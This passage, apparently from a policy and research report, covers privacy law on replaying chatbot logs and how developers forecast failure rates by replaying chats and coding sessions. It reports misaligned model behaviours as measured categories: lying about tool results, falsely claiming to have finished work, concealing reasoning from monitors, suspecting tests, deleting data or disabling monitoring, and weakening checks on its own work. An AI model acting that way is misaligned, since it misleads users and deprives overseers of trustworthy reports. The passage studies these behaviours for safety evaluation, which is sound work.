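| One failure rate for all visible traffic | Passes | Passes | Passes in almost any realistic case |

The EDPB uses salaries to show how subtracting one total from another can reveal one person's data. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and internal reports show that it has six engineers, five of whom are in one team and together earn €480,000. Anyone with both totals can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Subtracting failure counts can expose someone in the same way. If a developer reports 41 conversations about self-harm across a group of schools, and 40 for the same group without one school, that school had one such conversation, and its teachers may be able to guess whose it was.

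The draft also warns companies against calling data "de-identified" if individuals are still identifiable. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use that word for chats they keep. The GDPR still applies to those chats if someone could recognise the user from the text. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, so text that doesn't identify anyone today may become identifiable later.

Anonymity can also depend on who holds the data. The leading ruling is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. The Court of Justice held that such pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people.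 But the Board still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the Board when it collected them.

This departs from the regulators' 2014 opinion. As Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* explains, the regulators had considered whether the controller "or any other person" could identify someone, and had called for the raw identifiers to be destroyed. An independent research institute could now receive coded chats that are anonymous to it, if the text contains no identifying details. An evaluator working on the developer's instructions could not, because it is a processor. The ruling does not exempt the developer from data protection law, because the developer still has the accounts and the original chats. The guidelines remain a draft, and the public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB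 Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### Duties to monitor under the EU AI Act

The GDPR limits the use of logs, but Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Providers and the businesses that use these systems must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs record events and need not contain every prompt in full.

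General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude fall under different rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It doesn't require them to store chats. The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, lists privacy-preserving logging as one possible way to monitor a model after release.

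The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and, with narrow exceptions, creates no new permission to process personal data. A developer might still argue that its duties provide a lawful basis for the replay, since Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. This argument is stronger for a high-risk system, where the law explicitly requires performance data, than for a general-purpose model, whose developer could comply in other ways. The duties also strengthen the case for relying on legitimate interests, another basis under Article 6, because they show that lawmakers see a public benefit in finding failures.

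Most of the duties for high-risk systems have also not yet taken effect. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that in May member states confirmed a deal to change the obligations and timelines for these systems. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the postponed deadlines have been law since July.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

Those new deadlines came from one part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes the Commission's version, which would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest, subject to a balancing test and an unconditional right to object. Replaying chats to evaluate a new model would probably count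 as development.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed that companies can rely on legitimate interests for AI but thought the new clause unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In April the member states rejected the clause in their draft, a decision that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported as final. On 21 October the member states restored it in their negotiating position, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

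Readings of the new text differ sharply. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, and that the text's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen points out that the clause relies on the existing legitimate interests provision, which includes the balancing test. On that reading, the replay would still need a justification, but the developer would start from a stronger position. Users would have the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed.

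The position also contains a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would help little with measuring failures in conversations about suicide, because a developer that selected those conversations would be processing health data on purpose. A new article on pseudonymised data would add the main idea of *EDPS v SRB* to the GDPR, and processors would still be fully covered.

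The European Parliament has an equal say and has not adopted a position. Cornelißen reports that the Parliament expected to adopt one in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split within the largest political group has paused the Parliament's talks, so that date now looks doubtful. For now, a developer has to judge the replay under the existing GDPR.

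### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act relies mostly on opt-outs and doesn't require a lawful basis for each use. A business must keep its use of personal information reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes it has disclosed or to compatible ones. The law's list of business purposes includes fixing errors and checking the quality or safety of a service, so the October replay is much easier to justify than under the GDPR.

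California also gives companies that process data for others more freedom. Its regulations let a service provider use a customer's data internally, within limits, to improve the services it provides to that customer, even if the contract doesn't mention this. A contract can still forbid it, as many AI contracts do. The state's definition of de-identified data relies partly on promises. A business must publicly commit not to re-identify people and must bind recipients by contract. The EDPB gives such promises less weight and also wants technical protection.

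The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers, most doctors and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover symptoms that a person describes to a consumer chatbot. If a hospital uses a model on patient records, the AI company becomes a "business associate" and may use the records only as its contract and the law allow. It needs the hospital's permission even to de-identify them. To do so, it can either remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers some of what HIPAA leaves out. It requires consent to collect consumers' health data beyond what is needed to provide a service they requested.

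### A court order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also force a company to keep data that it promised to delete. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. It covered consumer chats, including those that users had deleted, and ordinary API traffic. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025.

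The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million de-identified consumer chats, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Producing such a sample was therefore technically feasible, and the court considered disclosing it acceptable under strict confidentiality rules. But the court was weighing the publishers' need for evidence against users' privacy under American litigation rules, and it did not decide whether a developer could use such a sample to test its models.

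For a few months, OpenAI kept many chats that it would normally have deleted, but only for the lawsuit. Under the GDPR, a company may keep data that it needs for legal claims even after a user asks for erasure, though how far this covers a foreign court's order is debatable. Replaying the same chats with a new model would be a separate purpose, and a user who had already deleted them would have a strong objection.

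## Replaying the logs of users who allow it

Under contracts and data protection law, developers have the most freedom to use chats from consumers who leave model improvement switched on. OpenAI used about 1.3 million of these chats to test deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that real users sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues ran the study to find out whether the failure rate in the replays would match the rate after release. Their method developed from production evaluations, which OpenAI described in December 2025. An early version of the study's list of misaligned behaviours also came from those evaluations.

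### From a logged chat to a forecast

The researchers take recent chats with the current model, pick user messages at random, and cut each chat off right after the chosen message. The part they keep is the prefix. The new model then writes only the next reply. If the chosen message was the user's fifth, the current model wrote the four earlier replies in the prefix.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that the researchers hadn't already listed. They add any that matter to the list, write grader instructions for each kind of failure, and then freeze those instructions. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that its grader flags. After release, the same graders label real chats with the new model, so a change of grader can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

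The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool call or claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. A reply counts as "fabricated facts", for example, only if the model presents something as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

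Such graders work only if models reason openly. OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra card that this model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A forecast of deception could therefore fall from one model to the next even if honesty had not improved.

The rates are per turn, but they depend on how the turns are sampled. Williams and colleagues describe drawing user turns uniformly, so a chat with 60 turns is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a chat with three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead describes sampling conversations uniformly and replaying the final turn of each, which gives both chats the same weight. If the model fails more often per turn in long chats, the second method gives a lower rate.

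### The chats left out

The researchers used only ChatGPT traffic from users who allow their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out chats with file attachments, because their software couldn't process them. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer.

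These exclusions remove whole kinds of work. People who upload a lease or a blood test result want different help from people who type a question, and most software that other companies build on OpenAI's models uses the API. The check after release had the same exclusions, so the study tests only whether visible traffic from before a release can predict failures in visible traffic after it. Even a perfect result would leave the failure rate at a bank or a hospital unknown.

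OpenAI's software also removed account identifiers and identifying details from the chats before the replay. This protects users but can distort the measurement. In April, OpenAI forecast a rise in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 and suspected that its de-identification process was causing false positives. This may be because a model working around a deleted name or date can appear to make things up.

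### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will increase. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and the hard prompts for seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those with no hard-prompt test, the simulation was correct for 84% of changes at least that large.

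Excluding extremism, for which the hard prompts could not show any change, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight cases and the hard prompts in nine, not much better than chance.

The simulation was wrong about only one of the large changes, and it involved a common failure. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce about a third less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns. The hard prompts didn't predict the increase either.

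### Predicting the rate itself

The simulation also forecasts a rate for each failure. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a failure that happens 10 times per 100,000 turns would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors are roughly ten times bigger.

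A correlation of 0.91 overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate strongly with the true rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a naive forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The naive forecast is harder to beat because many failure rates change little between releases. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 turns. An error of 3 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of three.

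| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of simulation | Error of naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
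| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The method performed best on lying about tool results, where the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It performed worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. If the replays had reproduced the real rate, 200,000 of them would have contained about 70 cases. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three, far too few for chance to explain the difference.

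To compare the forecasts formally, the researchers scored each one by how surprising it made the actual count. If θ is the actual failure rate and p the forecast, the loss per turn is

L(p) = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than the naive forecast's. The test of significance considers every possible way of swapping the two forecasts' results within categories. In about 66% of these arrangements, the simulation did at least as well as it had in reality (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it beats the naive forecast overall.

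This score gives common failures far more weight. The simulation's advantage on lying about tools counted about 70 times as much as its advantage on extremism, but its disadvantage on fabricated facts counted slightly more and outweighed both. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. That would be a poor reason to drop the category, because dropping lying about tools instead would have made the simulation look much worse.

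Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But the naive forecast reuses the previous rate, so by definition it is wrong by at least that factor in the first 11 categories. A developer can't tell before release which categories those will be. The result supports using the two forecasts together, with the previous rate as a starting point and a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

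### What the researchers committed to in advance

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 forecasts by filing their predictions and statistical tests with a public registry, so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. The preregistration history was untidy, and they published all of it.

| Version | Filed or corrected | Against the naive forecast | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
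| First forecasts | 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After the team saw the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Between March and April they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts but not the tests. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April and then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was a programming error that had worsened the hard-prompt forecasts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the naive forecast look bad.

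Only the March forecasts were made before release, and they did not convincingly beat either rival. The result against hard prompts has a p-value under 0.05 in the final analysis, but the researchers say it should not be called confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The hard-prompt forecasts were also a weak baseline. The researchers had to convert hard-prompt scores into rates in real use by fitting a line for each category to the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

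### Failures too rare to notice

The audit is meant to find failures that nobody has thought to count. Its one success so far is finding calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and it found the problem, so it would have given OpenAI a warning. But this was an easy case, because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1.

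For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real chats after release and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. To estimate how common a new kind could have been and still gone undetected, they assumed that the audit always finds a kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, which allows 0.5% for each.

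The number of times that a rare failure occurs in a large sample follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean λ is the sample size multiplied by the failure rate. The threshold is the rate at which the chance of nine or fewer occurrences is 0.5%:

Σₖ₌₀⁹ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k! = 0.005

The solution is λ ≈ 20, so the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 turns. This is twice the rate that would produce ten occurrences on average, because at that lower rate the sample would contain fewer than ten by chance 46% of the time.

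A failure just below the threshold would still happen almost 29,000 times in a month with a billion turns. The threshold also depends heavily on how many occurrences we assume an audit needs to reveal a pattern. If that number were 20 rather than ten, the threshold would rise to about 4.8 per 100,000.

Before release, the sample is usually smaller. The study had about 200,000 chats from GPT-5.2 to replay, and the same calculation for 200,000 turns gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 known failures were rarer than that in GPT-5.4, including unsafe help with self-harm (3.7) and encouraging delusions (5.2). If these five failures had been new, the audit could have missed them.

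OpenAI says the method can be expected to measure known failures only if they occur at least once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. A developer could detect such a failure but couldn't say much about whether it had become more common.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users' messages have changed since the old chats, or because the replay doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own chats with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

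forecast / actual = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's chats / GPT-5.4 on its own chats) × (GPT-5.4 on its own chats / GPT-5.4 in production)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulator on different chats, so it measures the effect of the prefixes. The second compares a model with its own replay, so it measures how realistic the simulator is. The two errors can offset each other. If changed prefixes made a forecast 1.6 times too high and the simulator halved it, the result would be only 20% too low.

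Most of the very large errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this problem.

The figure of 2.5 compares chats from December and January with chats from March. Both sets contain only chats without attachments from consenting ChatGPT users, so the figure measures how much one population's requests changed in a couple of months. It doesn't measure how those requests differ from an insurer's API traffic. If a model often misread insurance claims, neither set of chats would show it, and the error from changed prefixes would still look small.

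Even among the chats a developer can see, requests change quickly. A single model's failure rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers had sampled chats from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. A developer that must delete chats after 30 days may therefore lose less than it seems when forecasting the next release, provided that the month it has is typical.

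Replaying only one reply could cause another error, because the new model never influences the earlier part of the chat. Emotional reliance, which presumably builds up over many messages, occurred three times as often as forecast. The study doesn't establish why, and simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early experiments.

OpenAI has since changed how it reports simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company replayed GPT-5.5's chats with both models and compared the two simulations, so that any flaw affecting both equally would cancel out. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, with no significant change in other harmful content. It didn't adjust for testing many categories at once, so at its 10% significance level, about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

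The simulator seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's chats with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but an earlier simulator had underestimated it 21-fold, so this result is worth confirming in real traffic. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Forecasts are much weaker evidence when nobody can check them, and OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future.

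### Employees' coding sessions

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and servers that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because the model could delete real data or leak real passwords.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on roughly 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff, replaying GPT-5.4 sessions with GPT-5.5. The simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed nothing outside the code, it could run the command on the copy and return the true result.

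Another model tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and found failure rates that roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

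The method has since become part of OpenAI's safety reports. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff tasks with that model and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%), a difference too large to be due to chance. It flagged no task for either model at the highest severity level, which would indicate that the action was part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate at which the monitor would flag such behaviour in this kind of work is about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks.

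The comparison is less certain because Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Ordinary chats don't seem to have this problem. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed chats and 5.4% of real ones as tests. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags after OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

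### How far staff can stand in for customers

Staff sessions are the closest sample OpenAI can see of professional coding, which contracts otherwise prevent it from viewing. OpenAI says in its system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that the results do not directly measure safety in customer use, because staff and customer traffic differ.

Some differences between staff and customers are known. OpenAI reports that its staff widely use the highest reasoning settings, and suspects that the extra persistence is part of the reason GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5. A customer on a lower setting might see fewer of these failures. Staff are also likely to know how the models tend to behave and to notice when an agent is about to make a mistake. A small firm that lets an agent manage its only database has less protection, and the same mistake would do it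 more harm.

The comparison between two models can carry over even if the rates themselves don't, but only if the new model improves by a similar proportion on every kind of task. In the following invented example, long unattended tasks make up half of staff sessions but a tenth of customers' sessions.

| | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long unattended tasks | 0.24% | 0.10% |
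| Short edits | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Staff overall | 0.135% | 0.075% |
| Customers overall | 0.051% | 0.055% |

Staff would see 44% fewer failures with the new model, while customers would see 8% more.

Reweighting could correct for part of this. A developer may be able to record the reasoning setting, session length and number of tool calls without reading customers' code. It could then weight the staff results to match the customers' mix of tasks. But the developer would still be assuming that long tasks fail as often at OpenAI as at a hospital, which may have older software, stricter rules about patient records and fewer tests to catch mistakes.

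Replaying customers' own sessions would avoid that assumption, but it would need more than their logs. OpenAI's simulator became convincing only when it had the code as it stood at the time, a history of tool responses and a connection to internal services. A company that lets OpenAI keep its prompts for 30 days has not agreed to share this other material. Realistic replay is therefore harder for coding agents than the retention terms alone would make it, and it will probably get harder as agents work with more of their customers' systems.

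## Public chat datasets as a stand-in for private logs

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs, so some use conversations that people have agreed to make public. The best-known collection is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to offer a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. In return, users agreed to let the creators record their chats and publish them in anonymised form.

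### Who is missing from WildChat

Someone with a confidential contract or a frightening symptom had good reason to keep it out of a chatbot whose transcripts would be published. People who already had ChatGPT through a subscription or an employer had little need for a free substitute. Free access probably also attracted people who wanted to test what the models would refuse, and WildChat has a wider variety of toxic requests than other public chat datasets of its time. Replaying these chats might therefore overstate how often a model produces harassment and understate how often it gives bad medical advice.

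The chats are also short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the chats in its WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Long tasks that use tools are largely absent.

A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months are unreliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations and used only chats from before September 2024.

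### OpenAI's test against private rates

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the failure rates in these replies with those in ChatGPT after each model's release. The mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private chats. The WildChat result is clearly worse, but still surprisingly good for chats that people had with much weaker models two or three years earlier.

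These figures are probably geometric means, which give less weight to extreme misses. For GPT-5.4 with private chats, the published errors have a geometric mean of 1.75 and an ordinary mean of 2.6. Repeating GPT-5.2's private rates as a forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a geometric mean factor of 1.8. An outsider who has a developer's last published rates should therefore probably start from those, and use WildChat mainly for models whose developers publish none.

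Sheahan and Carroll's companion post gives different figures, mainly because it covers more models. One of them is o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus GPT-5 and o3 |
| Kinds of failure | 20 | 19 |
| Overall accuracy | Mean error of 2.44 | 95% of estimates within a factor of 11 |
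| Mean error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Mean error for misaligned behaviour, reasoning hidden | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The 2.44 describes a typical error and the 11 an unusually bad one, so they don't conflict. The difference between the averages of 2.5 and 3.6 is more informative. If both were calculated the same way, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have been around five- or sixfold, so WildChat's accuracy depends a lot on the model. The lists of failures also differ slightly. For example, the post includes biological risk and leaves out sexual content involving minors.

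### Agentic failures and hidden reasoning

WildChat is least reliable for failures related to agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task, and report errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories.

The 37-fold figure can't be on the same scale as the others. The six categories are among the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour whose mean error was 3.6, so their own mean error could be at most about 5.5. The post calls the 37-fold comparison "raw", so it may come from an ordinary average dominated by a few very large errors. It is good evidence that some agentic estimates were very wrong, but a poor guide to how much to adjust any particular one.

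The WildChat replays succeeded in one case, reproducing GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though no earlier model had behaved that way in the original chats. But all of these comparisons use ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic tasks than Codex, so the errors could be even larger for coding agents.

Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader made the average estimate only somewhat worse, and in the three-model comparison the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

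A real outside audit would have further disadvantages. OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with its production safety systems and used its own graders. An outsider who calls the model through the API may get a different system prompt and different tools and filters.

### What an error of threefold allows

Most categories had average errors within a factor of three. With a threefold error, an estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 turns could mean a true rate anywhere from 3.3 to 30. The estimates are precise enough to tell very common failures from very rare ones, but not to rank failures with similar rates.

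The 95% figure gives a rough idea of how far apart two estimates need to be. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.04 / 1.96 ≈ 0.53 orders of magnitude. For a comparison of two failures with independent errors, the standard deviation is 0.53 × √2 ≈ 0.75. The chance that the failure with the higher estimate really is more common is then

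Φ(log₁₀(ratio of estimates) / 0.75)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses ratios between GPT-5.4's actual rates as examples of what an evaluator might find.

| Pair of failures | Ratio of estimates | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate | 1.6 | 61% |
| Hate and violence | 2.8 | 73% |
| Sexual content and violence | 8 | 89% |
| Fabricated facts and extremism | 70 | 99% |

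Comparing models is harder, because two models often have similar rates for the same failure. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would show a given failure less often, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on replays of private chats were right 74% of the time for harmful content, though the two tests did not cover the same comparisons.

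WildChat is even less suited to showing that a failure rate is below a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator allows at most 10 failures per 100,000 turns and wants 95% confidence. With the same bell curve, the true rate could be up to 10^(1.645 × 0.53) ≈ 7.5 times the estimate, so the estimate would have to be below about 1.3 per 100,000. Five of the 20 failures in GPT-5.4 were below the limit, but the rarest occurred 2.2 times per 100,000, so none would have passed even with perfect estimates from WildChat. Replaying more conversations would reduce the random error but not the error from using the wrong conversations.

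### Who can check the substitute

The error factors exist only because OpenAI had private rates to compare with WildChat. Outsiders who need WildChat don't have such rates, so they can't find out how wrong it is. Only developers that can measure their own production rates can make this comparison, and they have little need for WildChat.

The error factors also apply only to the consumer ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI checked. They don't cover a bank's API traffic, for example, and may not hold for other companies' models. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models especially well because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

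Sheahan and Carroll tried this on other companies' models. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked an OpenAI model to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

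This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Petri's scores are test results, so they can't confirm a rate in real use. If newer models are better at most things, almost any two tests will rank old and new models in a similar order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Switching graders barely changed the ranking, but the second grader was also from OpenAI.

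Other developers could break the circularity by publishing the ratio between WildChat and production rates for each kind of failure. Williams and colleagues ask them to, but no other developer appears to have done so. Some related work compares public or synthetic data with private traffic for other purposes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* studied users' habits in private Bing Copilot logs and repeated its analyses on WildChat. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes an assistant in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. After each session, a classifier produces a short set of labels, and only these leave the live system. The paper uses the labels to check whether synthetic prompts resemble real requests, which is different from checking whether the two produce failures at the same rate.

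### Newer chats and coding sessions

More recent public chats exist, but they have their own selection problems. *sharetrawl* (2026) contains 244,484 conversations that people published through share links on ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and six other services, with updates until at least September 2026. *sharetrawl* warns that people share what is interesting, funny or outrageous. AI graders flagged harmful content in 6.15% of conversations, but the rate ranged from 2.28% for Perplexity to 10.37% for Grok, so the overall figure depends heavily on which services' links the collectors found.

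For agentic work, the closest equivalent to WildChat is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code. The sessions come from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their logs. Each log is linked to saved versions of the code, which makes realistic replay easier. But these developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code.

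Other collections are larger and rely less on people choosing to donate their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 *SWE-chat* sessions with 14,789 from chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions, nearly all from GitHub Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub shows these logs to anyone who visits a public repository, so the researchers didn't need developers to opt in. That removes the bias towards people who volunteer. The dataset also includes sessions that ended in errors, but it leaves out every private repository, where most banks and hospitals presumably keep their code.

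Private usage statistics show how small and unusual the donated datasets might be. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The data included timings and counts of tool calls but no prompts, code or replies. The median turn took 63 seconds, and 10% of turns took more than six and a half minutes. In the Claude Code sessions from *SWE-chat*, the median was about 20 seconds, and 10% of turns took more than a minute and a half. Differences between the products may explain some of this gap. If a developer published such figures for its own product, outsiders could reweight donated sessions to match the real mix of short and long turns, assuming, as is usual, that donated and other sessions have the same failure rate within each stratum.

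One comparison suggests that donated coding sessions can be a very poor guide to other people's sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce ran the same AI grader on *SWE-chat* sessions and on its own staff's sessions. The grader checked for severe cases of overselling, in which an agent misleads the user about what it has achieved, and of monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

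| Severe failure | *SWE-chat* sessions | Transluce sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
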